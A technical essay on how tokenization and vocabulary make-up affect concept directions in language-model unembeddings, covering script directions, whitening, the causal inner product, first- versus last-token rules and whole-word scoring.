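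Gurgurov and colleagues compared 900 Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts with versions in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier barely distinguished the scripts in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones. The weak early result is surprising because the two versions share few tokens, so even an average of their input embeddings should distinguish them.

The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state for one script from that for the other and added the resulting vector at every layer. At moderate strength, this usually changed the script of the output and largely preserved its meaning. A vector computed from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters in most cases. The reverse vector was less specific and sometimes shifted Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The vector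 seems to represent whether the script is Latin more than it represents any particular script. If the unembeddings have a similar component, English⇒Chinese and English⇒Arabic would overlap by more than the 1/2 that comes from sharing English.

The Serbian design is hard to apply directly to vocabulary vectors because they have no surrounding sentence to show which language a word belongs to. The Serbian word for water is "voda" in Latin letters and "вода" in Cyrillic, but "вода" is also the Russian word for water, and "voda" is also Czech and Croatian. Russian text is far more common than Serbian, so the Cyrillic token's vector will mostly reflect Russian, and the difference between the two vectors will include a change of language as well as script. Hindi in Latin letters has similar collisions. For example, people usually spell the Hindi word for "I" as "main", which is also an English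 word.

Another approach is to add up probabilities instead of subtracting vectors. Wendler and colleagues wanted to know which language Llama 2 favours at each layer, so they applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate states and computed

P(language) = Σ P(t), summed over every token t that could begin the correct word in that language.

For "flower", the summed probability includes the tokens "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word, each with and without a leading space. For "花", it includes the character and its first byte, E8. In the translation tasks into Chinese, both languages had low probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of English then rose, and Chinese overtook it only near the final layer.

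Summing avoids choosing one form of each word, and it also works for words without their own token. However, the sum includes probability that belongs to other words, since the byte E8 can begin 4,096 different characters and "f" can begin thousands of English words. The researchers limited this by using prompts with one obvious answer, so the other words should have had little probability. The method compares languages but doesn't isolate the effect of script, because the English and Chinese words differ in both language and script.

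Gurgurov and colleagues used a broader sum to measure script alone. They added up the exponentiated scores of all tokens that begin with a character of the native script, did the same for Latin, and took the difference of the logs:

m(x) = log Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(t)) over native tokens − log Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(t)) over Latin tokens.

They used m(x) to find the parts of the model that control the choice of script. Its slope at a given context may also serve as a script direction computed from unembeddings. The slope is the average unembedding of the native tokens minus the average unembedding of the Latin tokens, with each token weighted by its share of its script's probability. After a Serbian text, tokens that fit Serbian would have the most weight, which should reduce the influence of Russian and Czech, although each token's vector would still reflect every language that uses it. A token that is a lone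 byte belongs to no script, so a researcher would have to add such tokens by hand for Hindi in Llama 3.

Only some of these designs have results for the vocabulary vectors themselves:

| Design | Study | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|
| Two languages, one script | Marinov and colleagues | unembeddings |
| One language, two scripts (Serbian) | Karne | features of internal states |
| One language, two scripts (Hindi, Arabic) | Gurgurov and colleagues | internal states |
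| Sum over possible first tokens | Wendler and colleagues | probabilities computed with the unembeddings |
| Word forms within one language | Reif and colleagues | input embeddings and unembeddings |

The last design is the simplest when the concept is something other than language. Reif and colleagues computed each offset within a single language, so both words in a pair share a script and its average effect cancels. A researcher studying gender or plurals can do this separately for Russian and Spanish in the same model, then check whether the two directions agree. Pairing a Spanish singular with a Russian plural would needlessly add a change of script and language to every difference.

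## How the make-up of the vocabulary changes the geometry

Token form affects a concept direction through the word list. It also affects the causal inner product, the measure researchers use to compare directions, which depends on the covariance of all the unembeddings, with every token counted once. The token " king" has the same weight as a single byte or a fragment of computer code, and a word with six forms has six times the weight of a word with one. About 60% of the tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary are word pieces or non-English strings, according to Reif and colleagues. The measure therefore depends mostly on tokens that would never appear on a list of English word pairs.

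Park and colleagues count each token once because they expect separable concepts to be uncorrelated among words drawn from the vocabulary. They don't expect this in running text, where, for example, French passages might happen to be mostly about men.

For other purposes, weighting words by frequency works better. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) did this when computing the mean and covariance of a set of word vectors, then tested the whitened vectors on sentence-level tasks. Scores rose from 52.2 with equal weights to 66.9 with frequency weights in one comparison, and from 56.0 to 66.5 in another. The tasks didn't involve concept directions, but the results show that the choice of weights can matter a lot.

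### Whitening in two dimensions

Whitening shrinks the directions in which tokens vary most, so it should reduce the effect of form differences that are widespread in the vocabulary. In the earlier list of ten pairs, two pairs mix a token that has a leading space with one that doesn't. With the concept on the first axis and the leading space on the second, the mean difference was (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the concept axis.

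Suppose the unembeddings would have a variance of 1 along each axis without the effect of leading spaces. If a share p of the tokens have a leading space, and the space adds 4 units along the second axis, it adds 16p(1 − p) to the variance along that axis. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, with entries 1 and 1 + 16p(1 − p), and whitening divides each coordinate by the square root of the corresponding entry.

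| Tokens with a leading space | Variance along the space axis | Mean difference after whitening | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 | (1, −0.74) | 37° |
| 10% | 2.44 | (1, −0.51) | 27° |
| 50% | 5.00 | (1, −0.36) | 20° |

Every row uses the same word list and vectors, and only the rest of the vocabulary changes. At least 41% of GPT-4's tokens have a leading space, so the leading space is close to the most favourable case for shrinkage. A rarer property, such as full capitals or a script with few tokens, would shrink much less.

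Even in the best case, whitening does not remove the error. It is a linear operation, so it acts on each part of the mean difference separately:

Cov(γ)⁻¹ᐟ² (c + Σₖ δₖ uₖ) = Cov(γ)⁻¹ᐟ² c + Σₖ δₖ Cov(γ)⁻¹ᐟ² uₖ.

Every mismatch δₖ remains, but it multiplies a vector of a different length. Steering benefits more, because Park and colleagues multiply the direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which divides by the variance itself. In the 50% case, the steering vector is (1, −0.16). Adding t times this vector raises the log-odds of the unspaced "queen" over " queen" by 0.64t, compared with 3.2t for the uncorrected vector.

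The amount of shrinking is also partly a convention. The theory determines which directions should be orthogonal but leaves one free scale for each of the d dimensions. Park and colleagues set every scale to 1 and say they have no principle for preferring particular values. The 20 degrees in the table depend on these scales.

### When two properties go together

The assumption of no correlation fails for some form properties even within the vocabulary. Chinese tokens, for example, almost never have a leading space. An idealised case shows what this does to the angle between two directions. Let every unembedding be γ = Wc + Fu, where W is 1 for Chinese tokens and 0 for others, and F is 1 for tokens with a leading space and 0 for others. If S is the covariance matrix of W and F across the vocabulary, and G is the matrix with columns c and u, then

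Cov(γ) = G S Gᵀ, so Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = S⁻¹.

The right side contains neither c nor u, so the cosine between the two directions under the causal inner product is the same whichever two independent vectors the model learned for c and u. Working out the inverse shows that this cosine is −ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two properties. For example, if a tenth of the tokens are Chinese, none of these have a leading space, and half of the other tokens do, then ρ is about −0.30 and the cosine is about 0.30.

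The rule is only approximate because real unembeddings vary in many other ways. But an overlap between a language direction and a form direction may partly reflect which strings the tokenizer's designers put in the vocabulary.

### Do spaces and capitals really shrink?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the variance in a language model's unembeddings comes from leading spaces or capitals. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) proves that the k directions, out of d, with the most variance before whitening account for k/d of the average squared length afterward, whatever their original share. In the image model CLIP, whitening reduces the share of the top 95 of 768 directions from about two thirds to 12%. Spaces and capitals would also lose influence if they lie along the top directions.

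There is weak evidence that differences in word form don't dominate those directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) learned features from unembeddings with and without whitening, and found the features from unwhitened vectors incoherent. But in its example for "Queen", two of these unwhitened features responded most strongly to various forms of "king", so at least for this word, differences in form seem to have mattered less than the word itself.

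Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, ordered the directions of the unembedding space by variance and gave each difference vector a score, which is higher when more of its length is in the high-variance directions. In four models, mean differences for concept pairs scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on average, while differences between random tokens scored between −0.12 and −0.07. These results suggest that leading spaces don't dominate the high-variance directions. In a vocabulary like GPT-4's, only one token has a leading space in about half of all random pairs, so if spaces dominated those directions, random pairs should have scored higher than concept pairs with matching spaces.

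The same result weakens the case for whitening, because whitening also shrinks the concept's own direction. In the two-dimensional example, if the concept axis also had a variance of 5, whitening would divide both coordinates by the same number and the error would stay at 39 degrees.

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether the covariance's specific directions matter when transferring concept vectors from one language to another. They whitened the two languages' vectors with the real covariance before aligning them, then repeated the procedure with a fake covariance that had the same variances along random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real covariance beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time and the fake one did so 51.0% of the time, so the specific directions gave no measurable advantage for this task. The test doesn't cover comparisons between concepts within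 one language, which is what the causal inner product is for.

For concept directions computed from the model's internal states, counting only tokens from the relevant languages also barely changed the average score, which went from −0.274 with the full vocabulary to −0.275. Weighting tokens by frequency moved it to −0.350. But the score summarizes hundreds or thousands of directions, so a large change along a single one, such as the leading-space direction, could easily leave it almost unchanged.

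### Ordinary and causal inner products in two models

In LLaMA-2, whitening makes less difference than one might expect from the theory. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. They suggest that the model's initial weights or a side effect of training gave its unembeddings similar variance in every direction.

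The causal inner product still improved on the ordinary one. It reduced the frequency direction's overlap with other concepts and increased the overlap between language directions that should be related. English⇒French had a low ordinary inner product with the other language directions, but a high causal inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French. English⇒French remained nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, which does not involve French.

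The gap was much larger in Gemma-2B, where the ordinary inner product showed no sensible pattern but the causal one still did. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in Gemma-2B using vectors for categories of words, such as "animal" and "mammal". Making a text more likely to mention an animal shouldn't favour mammals over other animals, so the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors should be orthogonal to the "animal" vector. They were approximately orthogonal under the causal inner product but not under the ordinary one.

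The 2024 paper offers one possible explanation for the difference between the models. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output, so the origin of its unembedding space is meaningful. In a model with separate input and output matrices, the origin is arbitrary because adding the same vector to every unembedding does not change the model's output probabilities.

However, the origin alone can't explain the result, because adding the same constant to two words' vectors doesn't change the difference between them. Sharing one matrix between input and output could instead affect how far the vectors spread in each direction. Stretching a shared matrix along an axis also changes the model's input, so shrinking the context vectors along that axis no longer cancels the effect. The vectors therefore have to suit both input and output.

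Gemma-2B also has eight times as many tokens in its vocabulary as LLaMA-2, half as many dimensions, and different training data, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether the input and output embeddings share a matrix.

### Larger vocabularies and less regular offsets

Reif and colleagues compared more models by their success rate on the Patchscopes test, which asks a model to recognize the sum of a word's vector and an average offset. The offsets worked best in models with small English vocabularies of about 8,000 to 10,000 words, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. They worked less well in models with about 40,000 words, such as Falcon3 and Gemma2-9B, and sharing input and output vectors weakened them further.

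The researchers conclude that models with large vocabularies tend to store each word form separately instead of building it from a base word and a shared offset. They add that these models rely less on regular offsets between token vectors but don't necessarily encode less information about word forms.

Rarer words may be a simpler explanation for part of the trend. The researchers computed and tested the offsets on each model's own vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary includes rarer words, whose vectors may be noisier. The average would then fall even if common words were equally regular in every model. Testing only words that all the models store whole would separate the two explanations. The models also differ in size and training data, which may also contribute to the trend.

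If the trend is real, it creates a trade-off for anyone computing concept directions, since a larger vocabulary provides more single-token pairs but makes their differences less parallel. Let r be the length of a typical pair's individual deviation divided by the length of the part that all pairs share. If the deviations are independent, the mean of n pairs has a cosine with the shared direction of about

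1 / √(1 + r²/n).

With 11 pairs and r = 3, this is 0.74. Four times as many pairs would raise it to 0.91, but if r also doubled, it would stay at 0.74. A larger vocabulary therefore improves the estimate only if the number of pairs grows faster than the square of r. This seems likely for plurals and past tenses, which gain many pairs. But even Llama 3's vocabulary contains very few whole words with prefixes such as "un-", so for these a larger vocabulary could make the estimate worse.

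Larger vocabularies might also concentrate the variance in fewer directions, which would make whitening matter more. Acharya and colleagues found that the top tenth of directions holds 40% to 52% of the variance in Gemma 2 models, compared with 30% to 32% in Llama 3.2, and they link this to Gemma's larger vocabulary. But vocabulary size can't be the only cause, because they also found a share of only 26% to 27% in Qwen 2.5, whose vocabulary is larger than Llama 3.2's.

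### Why whitened vectors are nearly orthogonal

Critics of the causal inner product argue that it makes almost everything look orthogonal. They repeated the category analysis on Gemma with emotion words and with lists of unrelated words, and got much the same geometry as for animals. Random, untrained unembeddings gave similar results. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

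The high dimension of the space explains part of this, and whitening itself guarantees the rest. Let g₁, …, g_N be the centred and whitened vectors of all N tokens. Their covariance is the identity matrix by construction, from which it follows that

Σ (gᵢ·gⱼ)² / Σ |gᵢ|² |gⱼ|² = N²d / N²d² = 1/d,

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. The left side is the average squared cosine, with longer vectors counting more. In Gemma-2B, d is 2,048, so a typical cosine is about 0.02. This is true of any unembeddings, trained or random, so the average says nothing about what the model has learned. Only the pairs that depart from it can.

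The example of joy and sadness is a weaker objection than it seems. The researchers have replied that some texts make words for both emotions more likely, so the two vectors don't have to be opposites. Subtracting the sadness vector from the joy vector also still gives a direction from sadness to joy.

Park and colleagues added controls in the published version of the 2025 paper. When they replaced each category's parent with a random category, the cosine between the step and the parent vector moved far from zero. This should happen whenever the two categories are unrelated. If the category vector w and the random parent vector p are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between w − p and p is −0.71. The control therefore shows that high dimensionality alone does not make the step from a parent to its child orthogonal to the parent.

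The orthogonality could result from the word lists, because every word for a mammal is also on the list for animals. When researchers randomly reassigned the vectors among the tokens, the orthogonality remained as long as the lists overlapped in this way. When they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, it disappeared for the reassigned vectors but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the geometry of categories reflects meaning.

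The reply doesn't apply to pairs of separable concepts, such as gender and capitalization, whose cosine should be near zero both under the theory and by chance. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, so they focus on the pairs of directions that overlap.

Overlaps need a baseline too, because word lists can share tokens. Suppose that all token vectors are orthogonal and equally long, so that they contain no information about language. Let the English⇒French and French⇒German lists have n pairs each and m French words in common. The cosine between the two mean differences is then

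−m / (2n).

If the lists use the same French words throughout, this value is −1/2, the same as if each language added its own orthogonal vector to its words. The high overlap in LLaMA-2 between language directions that involve French could therefore come partly from repeated words. Computing the two directions from separate sets of French words would rule this out.

A cosine near zero with the capitalization direction is weak evidence that a concept direction is free of capitalization. Suppose a fifth of the pairs on a list gain a capital, and whitening leaves the capital step 0.45 times as long as the concept part. The expected cosine is then only about 0.09, which looks like zero on a heatmap scaled from 0 to 1. Noise lowers it further, to about 0.05 with five pairs and r = 3, so the least reliable directions tend to show the least overlap with capitalization. A large overlap, like the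 one between lower⇒upper and most language directions, is more informative, because neither whitening nor high dimension would produce it by chance.

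## First-token and last-token representations

Dropping every word that the tokenizer splits leaves some lists of counterfactual pairs too short to average reliably. A researcher can keep these words by representing each one with the stored vector of its first or last token. Neither choice is right in general, because the probability a model assigns to a split word is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

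### The log-odds of two split words

Let word a have the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. By the chain rule of probability,

log P(a | x) = Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

and the same holds for word b. Suppose the two words have the same first m − 1 tokens, called s, and first differ at position m. The model has read the same text before each shared token, so these tokens have the same probabilities for both words and cancel when we subtract. At position m, the model has read x and s in both cases, so there is only one context vector and one normalising term, which also cancels. This leaves

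log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = λ(x, s)·(γ(aₘ) − γ(bₘ)) + R(a) − R(b).

Here R(a) is the log-probability of the tokens of a that come after position m, and it is zero if there are none. (A comparison of finished words also needs the stopping probabilities described earlier.)

For two different single-token words, s is empty and both remainders are zero, so we get back the original log-odds formula. For other pairs, the result is not a linear function of λ(x), for two reasons. First, if the words share a beginning, the relevant context vector is λ(x, s). The model computes it by running its layers on the shared tokens, using its internal states for the earlier text rather than λ(x), so two texts with the same λ(x) can have different λ(x, s). Second, if tokens remain after position m, each remainder adds more context vectors and normalising terms that don't cancel, as the second token of "princess"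 did earlier.

Suppose we steer the model by adding a vector v to λ(x) just before it starts the word. The log-odds change by v·(γ(a₁) − γ(b₁)), because the probabilities of later tokens depend on the text and not on λ(x). If the two words share their first token, this change is zero for every v, so steering between them requires adding the vector at the step where their tokens first differ.

### When each rule is right

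The first-token rule uses γ(a₁) − γ(b₁). It gives the correct log-odds if the words have different first tokens and the model gives the rest of each word a probability near 1 after its first token. If only the direction matters, R(a) − R(b) just has to be the same in every context, because it then shifts all the log-odds equally.

The rule fails when the remainders depend on the context. The difference then compares all words that begin with a₁ to all words that begin with b₁, because all words that start with the same token share it.

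If both words in a pair have the same first token, their difference is the zero vector. Zero vectors shorten the mean difference without changing its direction, and rescaling the mean to length one removes this effect. But if the words share a first token in six of ten pairs, only the other four pairs determine the direction.

The last-token rule subtracts one word's final-token vector from the other's. The difference gives the odds of one final token against the other after the same text, so the rule is correct when the words share every token except the last. In most other cases, the final tokens follow different beginnings, so the model doesn't choose between them when producing either word. These suffixes may share grammar or spelling, but they often have little to do with the concept. For example, the last token of "patrolling" in LLaMA-2 is "rolling".

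The derivation applies only to unembeddings. For input embeddings, no probability formula gives a reason to prefer either rule. The last token's stored vector also differs from the model's hidden state at that token, which can reflect the whole word.

### Worked pairs from LLaMA-2

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) notes that LLaMA's tokenizer, which LLaMA-2 also uses, splits numbers into digits. Years are therefore a convenient source of pairs with known splits. The table includes two pairs for "one year later" and two for male⇒female. As before, "prince" is assumed to be a single token.

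| Pair | Tokens | First-token difference | Last-token difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | king; queen | γ(queen) − γ(king) | the same |
| 1999, 2000 | 1, 9, 9, 9; 2, 0, 0, 0 | γ(2) − γ(1) | γ(0) − γ(9) |
| 1960, 1961 | 1, 9, 6, 0; 1, 9, 6, 1 | zero | γ(1) − γ(0) |
| prince, princess | prince; prin, cess | γ(prin) − γ(prince) | γ(cess) − γ(prince) |

The years 1999 and 2000 differ at the first token, but that token doesn't determine the ones after it, so the first-token difference mostly compares the two millennia. Suppose that after "She was born in", the model gives "1" a probability of 90% and "2" a probability of 10%, and that "999" follows "1" 2% of the time and "000" follows "2" 10% of the time. The first-token log-odds of 2000 over 1999 are log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while the log-odds of the full years are log(0.01/0.018), or about −0.6.

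The last-token difference is worse because the same vector, γ(0) − γ(9), would represent both going one year later, from 1999 to 2000, and going nine years earlier, from 1999 to 1990.

For 1960 and 1961, the first-token rule gives a difference of zero because the two years share their first token. The last-token rule gives γ(1) − γ(0), which is exactly the right direction. After the model has written "196", the log-odds of 1961 over 1960 are the dot product of the new context vector with this difference.

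If the fragment "prin" is usually the start of "princess", its unembedding should largely reflect that word and so carry information about gender, even though the fragment doesn't look feminine.

Whether the first-token difference works depends on the text. Suppose that after "The king's only daughter was a young", "prin" has a probability of 30%, "cess" follows it 98% of the time, and "prince" has a probability of 1%. The first-token log-odds and the word log-odds are then both about 3.4.

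Now suppose the text is "The two brothers were both" and the tokenizer splits "princes" into "prin" and "ces". The model might give "prin" a probability of 20%, follow it with "cess" only 1% of the time, and give "prince" a probability of 0.2%. The first-token log-odds are log 100, or 4.6, in favour of "princess", but the full words "princess" and "prince" are equally likely, so their log-odds are zero. The first-token score is high because the masculine plural "princes" also starts with "prin".

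The last-token difference includes a mismatch in token form, because "cess" continues a word and "prince" starts one. Tokenizers tend to split feminine words more often than masculine ones, so many pairs on a gender list could have the same mismatch, and averaging would not remove it. The first-token rule avoids the mismatch because both of its tokens start a word, although one is only a fragment.

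With a different vocabulary, the opposite choice could be correct for this pair. If the tokenizer split "prince" into "prin" and "ce", the first-token difference would be zero and the last-token difference would be the right one to use. Therefore, neither always using the first token nor always using the last can work for a whole list, or for the same list in two models.

### The first differing token

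The exact formula suggests a better rule based on the first position where the words diverge, using the difference γ(aₘ) − γ(bₘ). This rule selects the first token for 1999 and 2000 and the last for 1960 and 1961. For 1969 and 1970, it selects the third, giving γ(7) − γ(6), which neither simpler rule would find. The two tokens also always follow the same text, so both start a word or both continue one.

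The rule ignores the remainders, so it makes the same error as the first-token rule for "prince" and "princess". It also requires a position where the two words have different tokens, which doesn't exist when one word's tokens are the beginning of the other's. For example, a tokenizer might keep the German "Mediziner" (male doctor) whole and write "Medizinerin" as the same token followed by "in". The words then differ only in whether "in" follows or the word ends, and leading-space vocabularies have no token for the end of a word.

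*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) compares the probabilities of complete answers and ends its plain-format answers with a line break so that no answer's tokens are the start of another's. This works well for scoring answers but not for estimating a concept direction, because the German pair would give γ("in") minus the vector for a line break. That difference would mostly represent the difference between letters and the ends of lines.

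The first differing token may also come at a point the model rarely reaches. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) measured how much probability models give to the tokens that could begin one of the permitted answers. For Phi-3, the median was 0.93 at the normal position but only 0.04 when the test supplied a shared beginning and scored the tokens after it. The log-odds between two answers are still well defined after a shared beginning, but they may compare two unlikely continuations.

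The rule can also make a list look more consistent than it is. The pairs 1960 and 1961, 1970 and 1971, and 1980 and 1981 all give exactly γ(1) − γ(0). A leave-one-out test on these pairs would find perfect alignment because the difference left out is identical to those that remain. The same would happen with words if many pairs differed only in the same two suffix tokens. Such a list contains only one observation, so it is better to count distinct token differences than pairs.

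### Does the first token settle the rest?

The first-token rule depends on the model being nearly certain of the rest of the word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested something close to this in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts hinted at a concept of two to four tokens without naming it. Given the concept's first token, the models produced the remaining tokens exactly in 89.9% of cases.

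*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the beginnings of correct answers to factual questions they had answered wrongly. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings combined. Part of this effect is due to the hint itself. In the paper's example, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess "Paris" without knowing the fact.

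Both results suggest that the remainder is often small when a prompt points to a single answer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary text, where several words with the same beginning may fit. A model can also produce the right continuation without being nearly certain of it. A continuation with a probability of 50% could easily be the model's first choice but would still contribute −0.7 to the log-odds.

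Gong and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves, using 500 words that are single tokens in all five models. They split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". They then used a linear map to carry the unembeddings back to an earlier layer and checked which of the 500 whole-word vectors was closest to the first piece's vector. The closest vector belonged to the right word in 29.0% to 58.2% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% by chance. The first piece therefore retains a good deal of the word's direction, but in most of the models it identifies the word no more than about half the time.

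This test may be too harsh on the first-token rule. Since "airport" has its own token, training would have done little to make the vector for "air" reflect airports. The fragment "prin", by contrast, has to reflect "princess", because the model normally needs it to write the word. On the other hand, "air" is related to airports, and many real fragments have no such connection to their words.

Another experiment used the model's internal state to rank the hinted concept against the full vocabulary and a set of candidate phrases. The concept ranked in the top ten in 39.5% to 63.5% of cases when it was represented by its first token's unembedding, and in 16.7% to 22.4% when it was represented by the average unembedding of its remaining tokens. More than 70% of the concepts in the full benchmark have two tokens, so their only remaining token is the last one. This makes the experiment close to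 a direct comparison of first-token and last-token representations.

This comparison favors the first token, because the method identifies tokens that the model is ready to output, and the model outputs a word's first token before the rest. But a concept direction computed from unembeddings is also meant to identify such tokens, so the result is still a reason to prefer the first token over the last.

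The first-token rule gives the same vector to concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", so it can't distinguish them. It separated none of 37 such pairs.

### Scoring answers by their first token

Studies of other kinds of linear structure have long used the first token as a stand-in for a longer answer. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a linear map could turn a model's internal vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the vector from which the model predicts the answer, "trumpet". They read the subject's hidden state at its last token but scored only the first token of the answer. For each of the 47 relations in their dataset, they counted the different first tokens among the answers. The table shows some of the counts for GPT-J, an early open model, and for LLaMA-13B.

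| Relation | Different answers | First tokens, GPT-J | First tokens, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| person's mother | 962 | 380 | 307 |
| person's father | 968 | 400 | 377 |
| company's chief executive | 287 | 208 | 194 |
| person's university | 69 | 37 | 35 |
| adjective's comparative | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| president's birth year | 15 | 9 | 1 |

For 26 of the 47 relations, every answer has a different first token in all the models tested. On average, the number of distinct first tokens is 93% of the number of answers for GPT-J and 92% for LLaMA-13B. The LLaMA-13B average leaves out presidents' birth years, which all start with "1", and their election years, which start with "1" or "2".

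These percentages are reported as the share of answers that the first token uniquely identifies, but the true share is lower. Of the 69 universities, 29 have names that begin with "University". The other 40 have 36 different first tokens in GPT-J, so at most 35 universities (51%) have a first token of their own, compared with the reported 53.6%.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* how such collisions distort results. When they asked OLMo-3-7B where people had studied, its next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A linear map that always predicts "University" would match the model in all 54 cases without identifying any institution. They found collision rates above 25% in 6 of the 47 relations and recommend scoring complete answers.

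These counts compare the answers with one another. A counterfactual pair is affected by a collision between its own two words, which may be much more common. For example, the answers "agreement" and "development" have different beginnings, but "agreement" begins with its partner, "agree". If a tokenizer splits such words after the base, both words in each pair have the same first token, so the first-token rule gives no difference between them, even though no two answers collide. A low collision rate in a published dataset therefore doesn't show that the first-token rule is safe for estimating a concept direction.

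Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They also scored multi-token answers by the first token alone, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token. They avoided this problem for antonyms and synonyms by keeping only single-token words, which left 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs. They also removed words that look alike in the two languages from their English–French list, which left 4,705 pairs. This reduces the number of words that share a first token with their translation, but French words with the same beginning can still share one.

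*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) still uses a similar shortcut on several of the same tasks. It accepts an answer if the next token begins with the first three letters of the expected word. This check would reject a correct but shorter token, such as "em" for "emperor", and would accept a wrong word that starts with the same three letters. It also ignores case, so on the capitalization task it doesn't measure whether the model capitalized anything. The paper acknowledges this and calls the measure a "next-token prefix score" instead of accuracy.

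Numbers cause many collisions in tokenizers that split them into digits. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability a model assigns to its final answer while it is still reasoning, using the answer's first token. In one problem, Qwen3-14B's final answer was 49, so the paper measured the probability of "4". But 420, 406, 40 and 44 also start with "4", and these were candidate answers at earlier steps. The paper treats the measurement as unreliable wherever it finds such a collision, and reports that the frequency of collisions depends on the task.

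Collisions can also make probabilities add up to more than 1. In an example from *Scoring the Wrong Question*, adding the first-token probabilities of every permitted answer gave a median total of 4.985, while counting each distinct token once gave 0.997. Checking that the answers have the same number of tokens doesn't reveal this error, so researchers have to compare the tokens themselves.

### Scoring the whole word

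The alternative is to use the chain rule. *JET* (2026) feeds the model each candidate answer and records the probability of every token given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* adds up the logs of these probabilities without adjusting for length. In one of their baselines, Gong and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens, which keeps long phrases from ranking low just for being long.

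Dividing a word's summed log-probability by its number of tokens is a mistake when comparing the two words of a counterfactual pair, because only the undivided sums give the log-odds of the two token sequences. Suppose "prince" has a log-probability of −3.0, and the two tokens of "princess" have log-probabilities of −3.0 and −0.1. The sum for "princess" is −3.1, so it is slightly less likely than "prince". The average per token is −1.55, which makes "princess" look about four times as likely.

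Whole-word scores can test a vector, although they do not provide one for "princess". A researcher could compute a male⇒female direction from first differing tokens, steer the model with it at each step, and measure how the plain sums change for complete words. After "The two brothers were both", this would show whether the direction favours "princess" specifically or any word that starts with "prin".

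## Averages and ordered sequences of token vectors

Representing "princess" by a single token ignores the rest of the word. The simplest way to use every token is to average their stored vectors. For a word w with tokens t₁, …, tₖ,

v(w) = (1/k) Σᵢ γ(tᵢ).

Averaging token unembeddings gives a multi-token word a single vector and leaves a single-token word's unembedding unchanged, so no pair has to be dropped. Averaging is also a standard way to get starting values when adding a word to a model's vocabulary. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline for both the embedding and the unembedding of a new token.

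### What the average scores

The softmax rule shows what a context vector's dot product with this average measures:

λ(x)·v(w) = (1/k) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x) + log Z(x).

All the probabilities on the right are for the token immediately after x. The average therefore scores "cess" as if it came directly after x, although in "princess" it comes after "prin".

After the text "The king's only daughter was a young", a model might assign a probability of 30% to "prin" as the next token and 1% to "prince". A new word has to start here, so "cess" might have a probability of one in a million. Averaging the log-probabilities of "prin" and "cess" gives −7.5 for "princess", compared with −4.6 for "prince". The average makes "princess" look about 18 times less likely than "prince", although the model is 30 times more likely to begin "princess" than to write "prince".

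### Order, length and the start of a word

The average of a word's token vectors doesn't depend on their order. Valois and colleagues give the example of Gemma 2, which splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit" and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad". Both words get the same average, so subtracting one average from the other gives zero. Exact ties should be rare in running text, because the first token would usually have a leading space and the two words would no longer consist of the same tokens.

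Averaging also shortens vectors. Centre the unembeddings by subtracting their overall mean, and suppose that a word's k tokens have unrelated vectors of the same length L. The dot products between different tokens are then about zero, so

|v(w)|² ≈ (1/k²) · kL² = L²/k,

and the average has length L/√k. This is 71% of the original length for two tokens and 50% for four.

In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) tested whether restoring the lost length helps. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens to an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters and compared more than 20 ways of choosing the initial vectors. The four versions below all use the same input embeddings, which are averages rescaled to the typical length of the model's existing Hindi token embeddings. Only the unembeddings differ. Lower loss means better predictions of Hindi text.

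| Unembedding of each new token | Loss before training | Loss after 50 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the pieces | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Average weighted by the pieces' length in characters | 7.26 | 2.72 |
| Longest piece only | 8.16 | 3.12 |
| Average rescaled to the typical length | 17.62 | 2.91 |

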